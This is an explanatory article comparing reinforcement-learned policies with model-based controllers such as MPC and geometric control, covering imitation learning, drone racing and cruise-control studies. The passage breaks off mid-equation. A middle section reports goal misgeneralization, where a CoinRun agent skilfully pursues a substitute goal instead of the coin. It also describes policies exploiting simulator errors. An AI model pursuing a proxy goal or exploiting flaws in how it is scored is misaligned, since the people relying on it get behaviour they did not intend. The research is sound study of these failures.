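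A learned policy can fit its data closely and still make a stable control loop unstable. Stability depends on how the command changes when something nudges the machine sideways. Data from a machine that stays on course show which command is right on course, but much less about how the command should change after a nudge.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from an expert's demonstrations makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the plant settles by itself after a disturbance and also settles when the expert controls it.

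The proof uses two plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other plant. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which plant is the real one. Sending no commands would be safe on both plants, but it would not imitate either expert. A policy that imitates the expert risks destabilising the plant it is controlling.

In simulations of such a plant, sending zero commands or random commands at first gave larger errors than the learned policies did, but those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy. Learned policies that committed to four or eight commands at a time did better than ones that reacted at every step, which makes sense because the plant settles by itself.

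The theorem covers imitation and offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions of its own. It does not cover a policy that practises in a simulator, because the policy's own errors take it into new states, where training can correct its commands. But a push harder than any in training puts the robot in states where the policy's commands have never been corrected, and each poor command may take it further from the states it practised in.

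Simchowitz and colleagues also found two ways to avoid exponential growth in error. Simple imitation works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the intended path, and knowing the plant's equations removes the difficulty in principle. But if the plant may be unstable and the learner has only demonstrations, no algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case.

Feedback can amplify errors as fast in an LQR loop outside its robustness margin as in a loop with a trained controller, but the engineer can calculate the LQR loop's margin in advance.

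### Unfamiliar situations that look familiar

Control engineers usually use an explicit estimator, such as an observer, to infer what the sensors don't measure, like the friction under a foot or the strength of a worn motor. In reinforcement learning, the policy more often receives several past observations at once, or has a recurrent network that carries memory from step to step. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that this largely removes the need for a separate estimator in walking robots, because the policy does the estimation implicitly.

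An explicit estimator can become nearly certain of a wrong answer when its model omits the true condition. Suppose its model includes only a healthy motor, which produces 1.0 units of force per unit of command, and a weak one, which produces 0.8. It gives them equal prior probability and assumes a measurement error of about 0.1. The real motor has jammed and produces 0.3. That reading is seven standard deviations from the healthy case and five from the weak one, so by Bayes' rule the estimator assigns a probability of 99.9994% to a weak motor. It cannot identify the jam because its model gives a jammed motor zero probability, which no measurement can raise.

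The same calculation can also warn engineers, because the reading was extremely improbable in both cases and they can set an alarm on that probability. A policy with a learned memory has no such number unless its designers add one. If it was trained on motors with strengths between 0.8 and 1.0, nothing in training rewarded a separate response to 0.3, and the policy may respond much as it would to a weak motor. Network confidence is a poor substitute for an alarm. *Exactness at Inference* cites earlier work by Hein and colleagues, who showed that ReLU classifiers can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

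Doyle's counterexample shows the same mistake in a controller derived from a model, where the Kalman filter treats the effect of a stronger motor as noise. A fixed policy with no memory fails for an even simpler reason, which is that it cannot adjust to a change at all. When Vernade and colleagues halved the damping in Half-Cheetah's joints, the trained policy's performance dropped sharply, although the old gait would still have suited the robot.

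### Simulator errors that training exploits

An optimiser tends to select behaviour that scores better in simulation than it would on the real robot. Suppose 100 gaits would perform equally well on the real robot, and each simulated score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4%. The gait with the best simulated score will then look about 10% better than it is. Training tries far more than 100 variations, though their errors are correlated, and it keeps moving towards those that score well, including those that do so only because of simulator error.

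Many simulator errors involve contact with the ground. Ha and colleagues describe early simulators that modelled contact with springs and dampers, which let a foot sink unrealistically far into the floor. Stiffer springs reduce the sinking but require much smaller time steps. Many newer simulators instead treat bodies as rigid and impose limits on friction. This is also an approximation, and a policy may learn to depend on some detail of it.

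Domain randomization makes it harder for a controller to exploit errors in the simulator, because a gait that depends on one exact value of friction will fail at others. It does not help with errors that every randomized version shares, such as faulty contact equations, because a gait that exploits them will score well in all versions.

Controllers designed from a model are also optimised, and Fujinami and colleagues warn that they can overfit to errors in a fitted model if the designer treats the model as exact. LQR usually has less room to overfit. With 12 state variables and 4 commands, its control rule has 48 coefficients, while a typical network has hundreds of thousands of weights. MPC has more freedom, since it can choose a whole sequence of commands that exploits a flaw in the model, but replanning at every step limits the damage.

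### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

In failures like these, the policy often becomes incompetent, and the robot flails or falls. A policy can also keep its skill in new conditions but use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) calls the first a *capability generalization* failure and the second *goal misgeneralization*.

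They demonstrated the second with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the policy still steered the character skilfully past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right end.

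The reward had been correct throughout. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour and the same score, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In another test, the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the network controlling the character had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

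The policy can also simply become incompetent at the same game. Langosco and colleagues give an example in their slides, which is changing the contrast of the image it receives.

A success rate alone can hide goal misgeneralization. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The coin often lies on the way to the right end of the level, so an agent can collect it by accident.

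A little variety of the right kind in training can greatly reduce this failure. Langosco and colleagues did so by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can score well in training while pursuing a substitute for the intended goal, if the two goals rarely call for different behaviour there. Let α be the fraction of training levels in which they do, and suppose training stops within ε of the best possible average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that meets this standard pursues the substitute perfectly in use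 and does badly on the intended task. The theorem does not show that training will find that policy, but in the paper's maze experiments, ordinary domain randomization produced such policies until α reached about 10% in two environments and 1% in a third.

Their remedy is to train the policy to minimise its largest *regret* on any level instead of maximising its average reward. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward on a level and the policy's reward. A second algorithm searches for levels with high regret and feeds them back into training, so a severe failure gains weight even if it is rare. In robust control, Fujinami and colleagues likewise minimise the largest gap, over a set of plausible plants, between a controller's cost and the best possible cost.

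Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward under any distribution of levels in the set. The proof assumes an ideal adversary and a correct reward in the rare levels, and it does not cover situations that the designers left out of the set. Practical versions of the method usually beat domain randomization, but still failed when the revealing levels were rare enough. On the most complex task, one version did worse than domain randomization because it estimated regret poorly.

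MPC computes its commands from a cost function that an engineer wrote, so it cannot learn a substitute for that cost during training. The engineer may still write the wrong cost, or the vision system may mistake something else for the target. These faults are easier to look for because the cost and the target's estimated position are explicit quantities in the program.

Behaviour outside training can be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations absent from training. They fitted scores to some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from an early stage of training often survived a later one.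 A small model of how such preferences develop could predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history.

This is encouraging, but the mazes were simple and the forecasts relied on data from many similar agents. The preference for shape may not hold even in other mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

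### How much data policy gradient needs

Training on a wider range of conditions takes more trials, so it matters how much a method learns from each one. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares two ways of controlling an unknown linear plant. One fits the plant's equations to measurements, then solves the LQR problem as if the fitted equations were exact. The other, policy gradient, adjusts the controller directly from the rewards.

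Let n be the number of state variables, d the number of commands, T the number of steps in a trial and N the number of trials. Tu and Recht calculated how far each method's cost remains above the optimum when N is large. The table gives their results, without constant factors, for a simple family of plants. The last column shows an example with n = 12, d = 4 and T = 100.

| Method | Excess cost | Trials needed, relative to fitted model |
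|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage of each command | at least nd²/N | 4 |
| Policy gradient, exact value of each state | at least Tn²d/N | 1,200 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | at least T²n³d/N | 1,440,000 |

The *advantage* of a command is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same state. Subtracting the reward expected under the policy removes much of the noise from the gradient, which is why the rows differ so much. The last column gives only a rough idea of scale because the constants are unknown. Tu and Recht also proved that, for this family, no method that tries noisy linear rules can improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor.

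An intuitive explanation for the gap is that the model is fitted to every step of a trial, since each step shows how a state and a command led to the next state. Policy gradient uses the rewards to estimate whether random variations in its commands helped, and noise later in the trial makes their effect harder to detect.

The assumptions are restrictive. The plant is linear and stable without control, the objective does not penalize commands, and the motors can cancel the predictable part of the next state in one step. The policy is a fixed linear rule, and the number of trials tends to infinity. Several of these assumptions help policy gradient by guaranteeing that it converges. Tu and Recht also supply it with exact values and advantages, which a real algorithm would have to estimate.

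In his blog post *A Model, You Know What I Mean?*, Recht tested both approaches on a simplified drone with two state variables, position and velocity, using trials of ten steps. A single trial was enough to fit the equations to three digits and obtain a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient had only two numbers to find, but its median run needed about 4,000 trials to match that result. Recht wrote the policy-gradient code himself and joked that it was surely wrong, but he also pointed out that there is no simple test of whether such an algorithm is working correctly.

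The same experiment shows the effect of training on a short horizon. Recht trained the controllers on ten steps and tested them on an unlimited horizon. Even after thousands of trials, policy gradient produced a stabilising controller at most 90% of the time. A short trial penalises a growing deviation only lightly, because a deviation that grows by 5% per step is only 1.6 times larger after ten steps.

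These comparisons don't settle how to control a walking robot. The fitted model does better in them partly because the system being controlled is linear, so more data bring the fitted equations closer to the true ones. A legged robot's equations change whenever a foot lands, slips or lifts, and no amount of data will correct a model of the wrong form. Even a good model may be hard to use. Ha and colleagues note that optimising over many possible contacts in real time takes a lot of computation, and that feeding camera images directly into such a controller is very difficult. A trained network needs only one quick calculation per command.

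Simulating a thousand falls takes some computing time, whereas a thousand falls on a real humanoid would destroy the machine. If an accurate simulator is already available, needing a thousand times as many trials may be acceptable. But someone has to build that simulator, and a controller trained in it then depends on a model, as a controller derived from physics does.

### What theory now guarantees for learned policies

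The strongest guarantees apply to *tabular* problems, which have so few states and commands that a program can store a separate value for every combination. Vernade and colleagues explain that standard algorithms converge on these problems if they keep trying every command in every state. Other algorithms have guaranteed limits on how much reward they lose while learning. These results don't scale to robots, because dividing each of 12 state variables into just ten intervals gives a trillion states.

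Methods that represent values as a weighted sum of fixed features also have guarantees, but much of this theory does not hold for neural networks. The usual update for the critic can diverge, and SAC and TD3, two widely used algorithms for continuous commands, have no guarantee of convergence. Researchers have proved some results for networks and designed sounder updates, but few practitioners use these updates. Learning from incomplete measurements is provably intractable in general, though recent work has identified classes of problems where it is tractable.

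Even a proof that training converges to the highest possible average reward would not guarantee good performance in states that have no weight in that average. Some safe reinforcement learning methods come closer to what a control engineer would ask for, because they guarantee that the system stays within stated constraints even while it learns. Vernade and colleagues still list reliable performance under changed conditions and model errors as an open problem.

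## Comparisons in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can give two controllers the same plant, starting state and disturbances. They can repeat a trial a thousand times and change one property of the plant between runs. For a simple plant, they can also compute the best possible result and measure how far each controller falls short of it. Studies that compare controllers this way have reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they differed in the information they gave each controller.

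### Cruise control with a known optimum

In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) used both kinds of controller to keep a car one second behind the car in front. The three state variables are the error in the gap, the difference in speed, and the following car's acceleration. The cost function is an equally weighted sum of the sizes of the gap error, the command and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Model predictive control (MPC) used the car's equations as its model, and the reward-trained policy learned over a million steps in a simulator built from the same equations. Lin and colleagues also optimised all the commands of an episode at once to find the optimum.

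With an exact model, MPC planning five seconds ahead came within 0.1% of the optimum. The policy's average cost was 5.8% above the optimum across 75 starting conditions from the training range. In simulated cut-ins, the car in front started 10 to 20 metres too close, whereas training had covered gap errors of up to 5 metres. MPC stayed at the optimum in these tests, but the policy's excess cost rose to 17.2% and grew as the starting point moved further from the training range.

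That result required a long enough horizon. From one starting condition, MPC's cost was almost 15 times the optimum with a horizon of 2.7 seconds, but only 2.2% above the optimum with 2.8 seconds. Lin and colleagues suspect that their cost function caused this sudden change, since a quadratic cost gave a smoother transition. If they had used 2.5 seconds without checking longer horizons, they would have reported that the learned controller performed far better than MPC.

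They then tested both controllers with errors in the model. A real car responds to a command after a delay, which the equations left out. With delays of up to 0.2 seconds, the two controllers had similar costs. At 0.4 seconds, a typical figure for a truck with a combustion engine, MPC kept oscillating around the desired gap while the policy settled. On a detailed model of a 2015 Toyota Prius, the two again performed similarly at low speeds, but MPC did much worse at high speed, when the car reached its power limit. In standard driving cycles on the same model, MPC's cost exceeded the policy's by 7.5% in city driving, 22.2% in aggressive driving and 52.2% on the highway.

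MPC had the higher total cost, but in all three cycles the car intruded less into the intended gap under MPC than under the policy, a difference that a driver would care about. In the aggressive cycle, it came at most 1.2 metres too close under MPC and 2.2 metres under the policy. MPC's total cost was higher because its ride was rougher, with a peak jerk on the highway about five times the policy's. The researchers had chosen equal weights without a specific purpose, and weighting distance more heavily could have changed the ranking.

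Nobody has established why the policy coped better with the wrong model. Lin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning allows for random changes of state, but their simulator had no random disturbances. The jerk figures suggest another explanation. MPC found the exact optimum for its model, which required sharp corrections, and a delay makes sharp corrections overshoot. LQR with a heavy penalty on deviation has the same weakness. The policy had learned a smoother approximation of the optimum.

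The MPC in this study was also basic. Earlier road tests had measured the Prius's delay at 0.2 seconds, so an engineer could have included this delay in the model. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try a robust version of MPC. They kept the best of three trained policies.

### How much model error favours learning

Two years earlier, in *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control*, Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2017) looked for how much model error it takes for learning to outperform MPC. Each controller had to swing up and balance a pendulum hanging from a cart, and bring the cart back to the centre without letting it stray more than 2.4 metres. Both controllers were designed for a frictionless hinge. The researchers then added friction, with a coefficient of up to 0.2, and measured each controller's regret, meaning how far its cost exceeded the lowest possible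 for that amount of friction.

The answer depended on how each controller could adapt:

| MPC | Trained policy | Which had the lower regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, fixed model | Practises on the changed plant | Policy, above a friction of 0.04 |
| Ideal, fixed model | Fixed | Policy, from a friction of 0.09 |
| Ideal, estimates the friction | Practises on the changed plant | MPC, at every friction tested |
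| Real-time, estimates the friction | Practises on the changed plant | Policy up to 0.07, then MPC |

Koryakovskiy and colleagues give the first row as their break-even point. At a friction of 0.04, the energy the system used differed by 6.1% from the frictionless case. But the policy had an extra 5% of training on the changed plant, while MPC kept its old model. The extra training was 10,000 episodes of up to five seconds each, or at most about 14 hours.

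When neither controller could adapt, the policy had an advantage at higher friction, but it drove the cart past its limits at a friction of 0.12, while ideal MPC did so at 0.18.

The result changed when the software fitted the friction coefficient to recent measurements and put the new value into MPC's model at every step. Ideal MPC then had about a tenth of the regret of the policy that had practised. This needed no practice runs, but the researchers had specified in advance that the unknown quantity was friction in the hinge. A policy can practise on the changed plant without anyone identifying what has changed.

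"Ideal" here means that the simulation ignored the time MPC took to compute each command. To make MPC fast enough for real use, the researchers shortened its horizon from five seconds to three, and it performed considerably worse.

### The advantages earlier drone studies gave to learning

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier comparisons of trained policies with conventional drone controllers had been biased towards the trained policies, and repeated the comparison on equal terms. Several papers had reported that trained policies followed a set path more accurately than conventional controllers. Trained policies had also beaten human pilots at drone racing, and by 2025 many drone researchers regarded it as settled that they performed better.

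Their conventional controller was a *geometric controller*, which computes the commands for a quadrotor in two stages. The outer stage works out the acceleration that the drone needs:

desired acceleration = path's acceleration − Kp × position error − Kv × velocity error

The controller also adds enough thrust to cancel gravity. A quadrotor can produce thrust only along its own axis, so the desired acceleration determines how far it must tilt. The inner stage turns the tilt error into torques in a similar way. The whole controller has eight adjustable numbers, called gains. The policy and its critic together had 275,717 adjustable numbers, which PPO set over 200 million simulated steps in about half an hour.

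Kunapuli and colleagues identified three advantages that researchers often gave only to the policy. First, training adjusts a policy to maximise the score that the experiment will report, while engineers usually tune a geometric controller's gains by hand until it flies well enough. Second, a policy may train on the fast paths used in the test, while the gains are tuned during gentle hovering. Third, the policy receives information about the coming path. A drone must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so a controller without the path's acceleration as an input responds only after the drone has fallen behind.

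Their survey of earlier work gives the most support to the complaint about the objective. It includes four papers that compared a policy with a geometric controller, and in all four only the policy had been optimised for the objective. But three of them trained the policy without the test paths and without a view of the path ahead, so the policy had no advantage in those two respects. The fourth, on a 2023 system called DATT, gave the policy all three advantages and gave the geometric controller incomplete information about the path.

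To remove differences between the controllers' setups, Kunapuli and colleagues automatically tuned the geometric controller with the reward and family of paths used to train the policy. They also gave both controllers the next ten points of the path. The drone had to follow looping curves at random speeds, extending up to 2 metres either way along each axis. The fastest curves require an acceleration of 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice gravity.

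The reward, with a maximum of 15, was

15 × exp(−position error/δ) − 4 × heading error − small penalties for errors in velocity and rotation rate

The tolerance δ fell from 0.8 to 0.1 metres during training. A position error of 10 centimetres loses 1.8 points when δ is 0.8 metres and 9.5 points when it is 0.1 metres, so the policy could learn to approach the path before it had to follow it precisely.

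All the corrections helped, but by very different amounts. On a quadrotor with a rigid arm, the fully corrected geometric controller scored 13.79. It scored 13.70 with gains tuned for hovering, 13.49 with gains set by hand, and 11.94 without the path information. The policy's score also fell without that information, from 13.62 to 11.56. A study that gave the path information only to the policy would therefore have found it 1.7 points ahead, although it was 0.2 behind when both controllers had the information.

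This list leaves out some conditions for a fair comparison. If one controller may practise on the changed plant, the other should be able to update its model, which is why Koryakovskiy's break-even point moved so much. Both controllers should also receive comparable tuning effort. Because training is random, researchers should train the policy several times and report all the runs. Kunapuli and colleagues report the spread over 1,000 trials of each controller, which covers different starts and paths but does not show how much the results would change if the policy were trained again.

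### Results on equal terms

The table gives the average rewards from tests of 1,000 trials each. The controllers were trained or tuned on the same kind of task they were tested on, except where the table notes otherwise.

| Test | Trained policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor following a path | 14.20 | 13.45 |
| Quadrotor with arm, following a path | 13.62 | 13.79 |
| Quadrotor with arm, flying to a point and hovering | 13.92 | 13.76 |
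| Quadrotor with mass, inertia and thrust varied by 20% | 13.56 | 12.16 |
| Motor dynamics present, but absent during training or tuning | 2.94 | 12.71 |
| Motor dynamics present in both | 13.05 | 12.60 |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude from the path-following tests that geometric control earns more reward and that learning has only a slight advantage in position error. Their figures support the claim about reward only for the drone with an arm. On the plain quadrotor, the learned policy earned 0.75 more reward, over four times the geometric controller's lead on the drone with an arm. In the published abstract, they describe geometric control as "on par or better than RL in most practical settings". "On par" is reasonable for most of the tests, where the difference is under one point in 15, but the policy was ahead in four of the six tests.

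The claimed advantage of geometric control in slow tasks is based on the error after the drone reaches the path. In plots of error over time, the geometric controller's error fades to zero, while the trained policy keeps a small permanent offset. An average over a whole flight also includes the larger errors at the start, where the policy was better, so the result depends partly on the length of the flight.

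Koryakovskiy and colleagues found the same offset in their policy, which left the cart 5 to 8 centimetres from its target even after they added a reward term to pull it closer. Lin and colleagues avoided a quadratic penalty because it was known to leave policies with large permanent errors. When errors are squared, an error of 1% of full scale receives a ten-thousandth of the penalty for a full-scale error, so removing it barely improves the reward.

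Where speed was essential, learning won clearly. In a test of ball catching, the drone with the arm had to reach the place where a thrown ball would come down. One policy observed the tip of the arm, and another observed only the drone's centre of mass, as the geometric controller does. The figures are catch rates over 100 trials:

| Time available | Policy observing the arm tip | Policy observing the centre of mass | Geometric controller |
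|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The policy that observed the centre of mass had no better view than the geometric controller, yet it caught more than twice as many balls when given the least time. So the limited view doesn't explain the gap. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect the cause is the geometric controller's two-stage structure, in which it first computes a tilt and then corrects towards it. With two seconds, the three controllers performed almost equally well.

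### Wrong masses and missing motors

Engineers usually use domain randomization to train policies, but they can also tune a geometric controller on randomized drones. Kunapuli and colleagues did both, varying the drones' mass, inertia and thrust by 0%, 20% or 40%, and tested every version on drones that varied by 20%.

The policies earned rewards of 13.35, 13.56 and 13.51, and the geometric controllers earned 12.01, 12.16 and 11.83. The researchers conclude that learning is better suited to randomization. They are right, but the benefit was modest. Randomizing by 20% gained the policy 0.21 points, while the geometric controller gained about 0.15, which is small enough to be chance. The policy had most of its lead without randomization, and these figures aren't enough to explain why.

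Part of the geometric controller's trouble comes from its equation, which cancels gravity using the mass it has been given. If the drone is 10% heavier than that and Kp is 10 per second squared, it hovers about 10 centimetres too low, because only a position error can produce the missing thrust. Tuning the eight fixed gains can raise Kp and shrink the error, but it can't correct the assumed mass. Engineers would normally add an estimator for the mass, or a term that builds up thrust for as long as the error persists, but the controllers in this test had neither.

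The test with motors produced the most abrupt failure. In the simplest simulator, thrust changes as soon as the controller commands it. Real motors take time to change speed and have a maximum speed. When Kunapuli and colleagues added these effects, the score of the policy trained without them fell to 2.94, with a typical position error of 86 centimetres. They think it had learned to switch between extreme commands, which motors with a lag cannot follow. A new policy trained with these effects scored 13.05, the highest in that test.

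The geometric controller's equations do not model the motors either, but the version tuned without them still had a reward of 12.71. Retuning it with the motors left the reward about the same (12.60) but cut its position error from 23 to 18 centimetres.

An engineer could not have predicted this failure from the policy's good scores in the simple simulator, but might have predicted it by plotting the policy's commands, which jumped between extremes. For the geometric controller, the engineer could also have linearised the loop around hover and calculated in advance how much motor lag it would tolerate.

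### Deciding whether learning is worth trying

In all of these studies, researchers had to train a policy before they could tell whether it was worth having. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a test that engineers can run before training, using a model and some recordings of the plant. The test checks whether the model's errors worsen control performance, and then whether those errors follow a pattern that a controller could learn.

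The procedure begins by finding how large the disturbances must be for the model to account for every recorded movement. It then draws random disturbances of that size and simulates two MPC controllers. The nominal one assumes no disturbance. The other, the oracle, knows the whole sequence of disturbances in advance. The *knowledge advantage* is

κ = average of (1 − oracle's cost/nominal controller's cost)

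where the average covers many starting states and disturbance sequences. If the nominal controller's cost is 100 and the oracle's is 89, κ is 0.11. When κ is close to zero, even perfect knowledge of the disturbances would hardly help, so the procedure recommends MPC and stops.

A high κ could still come from pure noise, which the oracle can predict but no real controller could. The learnability test therefore measures how strongly the model's prediction errors depend on the immediately preceding state and command. Its coefficient runs from 0 for independence to 1 and can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships.

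With limited data, even unrelated quantities give a coefficient above zero. To find out how far above, the software pairs the errors from each recording with the states and commands from another, and repeats this 999 times. Let d be the real coefficient and q the value that only 5% of the shuffled ones reach. The learnability is

ρ = (d − q)/(1 − q), or zero if d is below q

Schulte and colleagues tried the procedure on five control problems, then checked its recommendations by training policies with two algorithms, PPO and SAC, five times each per problem. The table shows the better algorithm's average cost, where lower is better.

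| Problem | κ | ρ | MPC cost | Best policy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, noise in cart speed | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Cart and pole, noise in all four states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Cart and pole, friction and uneven track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | not needed | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, unmodelled lift near the ground | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

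On the uneven track, the force missing from the model depends only on the cart's position and speed, so the model's error follows a pattern. All five SAC policies beat MPC there, by 7.6% on average, although PPO failed to converge. In the reactor, two of the model's reaction rates were wrong, by 5% and 10%, but the process changes so slowly that MPC could correct the effects as they appeared. A model with errors can therefore still be adequate for control, and an engineer can't tell whether it is from the size of the errors alone.

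Screening took 3 to 10 minutes on the four problems where it resulted in a recommendation against learning. Tuning and training the best policy on those problems took 21 minutes to about three hours.

The comparison covered only five problems, and only one of them passed the screening. It favored the policies in one respect, because they trained with the disturbances present while MPC kept the settings that suited the undisturbed plant. It disadvantaged them in two others. They trained for between 250,000 and 3 million steps, far fewer than the 200 million in Kunapuli's study, and the quadrotor's policies trained on a reward that differed from the cost used to judge them. With longer training, the policies might have won some of the comparisons they narrowly lost.

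Passing the screening doesn't mean reinforcement learning is the best remedy. On the uneven track, the high ρ shows that the missing force is predictable from the state and command, so an engineer could fit that force to the recordings and add it to MPC's model. Schulte and colleagues mention this approach but do not include it in the comparison.

The knowledge advantage also compares one MPC with another, so it can't detect benefits unrelated to disturbances. If MPC is too slow for the machine, or if the controller has to work from camera images, a policy may be better even when κ is zero. The procedure doesn't yet scale to large robots. Estimating the disturbances took over two hours for a chain of masses with ten measured values, while a humanoid with 29 joints has 58 joint angles and velocities.

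### What a simulator leaves out

A simulation can pause while the controller computes its next command. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, MPC with a five-second horizon took 182 seconds to compute the commands for one episode in Python, and the trained policy took 0.7 seconds. If that episode lasted 20 seconds, as the training episodes did, MPC took about 0.9 seconds to compute each command, although a new one was due every 0.1 seconds. Faster code would narrow the gap. The performance figures that Lin and colleagues report include no penalty for late commands.

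Random trials also reveal little about rare failures. A controller that succeeds in all of 1,000 trials may still fail as often as about three times in a thousand, at 95% confidence. Deliberate searches can find failures that random trials miss.

Researchers can simulate only the errors they have thought of. In these studies they chose the delay, the hinge friction, the wrong mass and the motor lag, and wrote an equation for each. Even Kunapuli's simulator with motors assumed that commands arrive without delay. Kunapuli and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real drones, but name the lack of hardware tests as a main limitation.

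*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments with policies trained to balance a pole on a cart in simulators whose physical equations differed in accuracy. Policies trained on an accurate model withstood disturbances and small differences between the equations and the apparatus. Policies trained on a poor model also performed well in simulation but failed on the physical cart.

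## Comparisons on real machines

Hardware tests expose controllers to errors that a simulator may leave out, such as a battery whose voltage sags at full power or a camera knocked out of alignment by a crash. These tests are slow and expensive, so few researchers have run both kinds of controller on the same machine. The most careful comparisons come from drone racing. Work with racing cars and a house in Indiana provides a different kind of evidence.

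### Seven gates, three controllers

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained policy with two model-driven controllers on a racing quadrotor. The main track, Split-S, has seven gates in an indoor arena about 30 metres square. Two gates are stacked, so the drone must fly through the upper one and dive straight back through the lower one. Thirty-six cameras on the walls measured the drone's position.

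*Trajectory tracking*, one of the model-driven controllers, starts from a plan for the fastest possible lap, which takes hours to compute. In flight, MPC penalises the squared difference between the drone's state and its planned state at each instant. *Contouring control* is a form of MPC that follows a path without a fixed schedule. Its cost function rewards progress along the path and penalises distance from it.

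The policy had no path to follow. At each step its reward was

(previous distance to next gate − present distance) − 0.01 × rotation rate

with −10 for a collision and +10 for finishing. Closing a ten-metre gap earns about ten points by any route, but discounting makes early progress worth more, so the policy learns to hurry.

The researchers designed all three controllers with the same simple equations for the drone, then tested them in two simulators, one using those equations and one with detailed aerodynamics, and on the real drone. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

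| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Detailed simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The policy trained on reward was the slowest of the three controllers where the physical model was nearly correct, but the fastest where the model was wrong. The trajectory-tracking controller crashed the real drone immediately after launch. A plan for the fastest possible lap uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.05 seconds puts it a metre behind its planned position.

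Engineers can make both model-driven controllers reliable by slowing them down. In earlier work, trajectory tracking completed every real flight when the planner left some thrust unused, and its laps averaged 6.12 seconds. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it cautiously at the track. The policy's laps were 13% shorter than those of trajectory tracking and 8% shorter than those of contouring control, but it failed in 15% of its attempts.

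### Better optimiser or better objective

Song and colleagues used simulation to test two explanations for the policy's success. Reinforcement learning might find better commands than MPC for the same objective, or it might be able to use a better objective.

To compare the optimisers, researchers trained a policy until it stopped improving, using the same quadratic trajectory-tracking cost and weights as MPC. MPC followed the plan more closely than this policy in both simulators. Both controllers achieved the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator and performed much worse with detailed aerodynamics. Learning therefore had no advantage as an optimiser.

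They then used one learning algorithm to train two policies, one to track the plan and the other to make progress towards the gates. Neither training run used domain randomization. Both policies flew well in the simple simulator. With detailed aerodynamics, the tracking policy failed, but the progress policy still passed every gate. It had learned to fly nearer the centre of each gate, which left more room for error. Song and colleagues conclude that learning performed better because it optimised a better objective.

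The tests support that conclusion, but they did not include MPC with the gate-progress objective. Song and colleagues say that classical methods cannot optimise this objective because it is nonconvex. If so, the choice of optimiser also matters, since it determines which objectives an engineer can use. The plan also affects the result. Trajectory tracking worked on the real drone when the plan left thrust in reserve, so the failures don't show that tracking is unsuitable in general. In the real flights, the policy also had an advantage unrelated to its objective, because its simulator included the drone's measured delay and varied its drag and thrust.

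### A predictive controller in a tunnel

A year later, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) responded with a better model-based controller in *MPCC++*. Two of them had worked on the earlier comparison.

The older contouring controller avoided the gate frames by penalising distance from the path more heavily near each gate. This put speed and safety into the same sum. A heavy penalty slowed the drone, and a light one let it clip a gate. Krinner and colleagues took collision avoidance out of the cost and made it a constraint. They drew a square tunnel around the path, wide between gates and narrowing to fit through each opening. Across one direction of the tunnel, the constraint is

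0 ≤ (p − p₀)·n ≤ 2W

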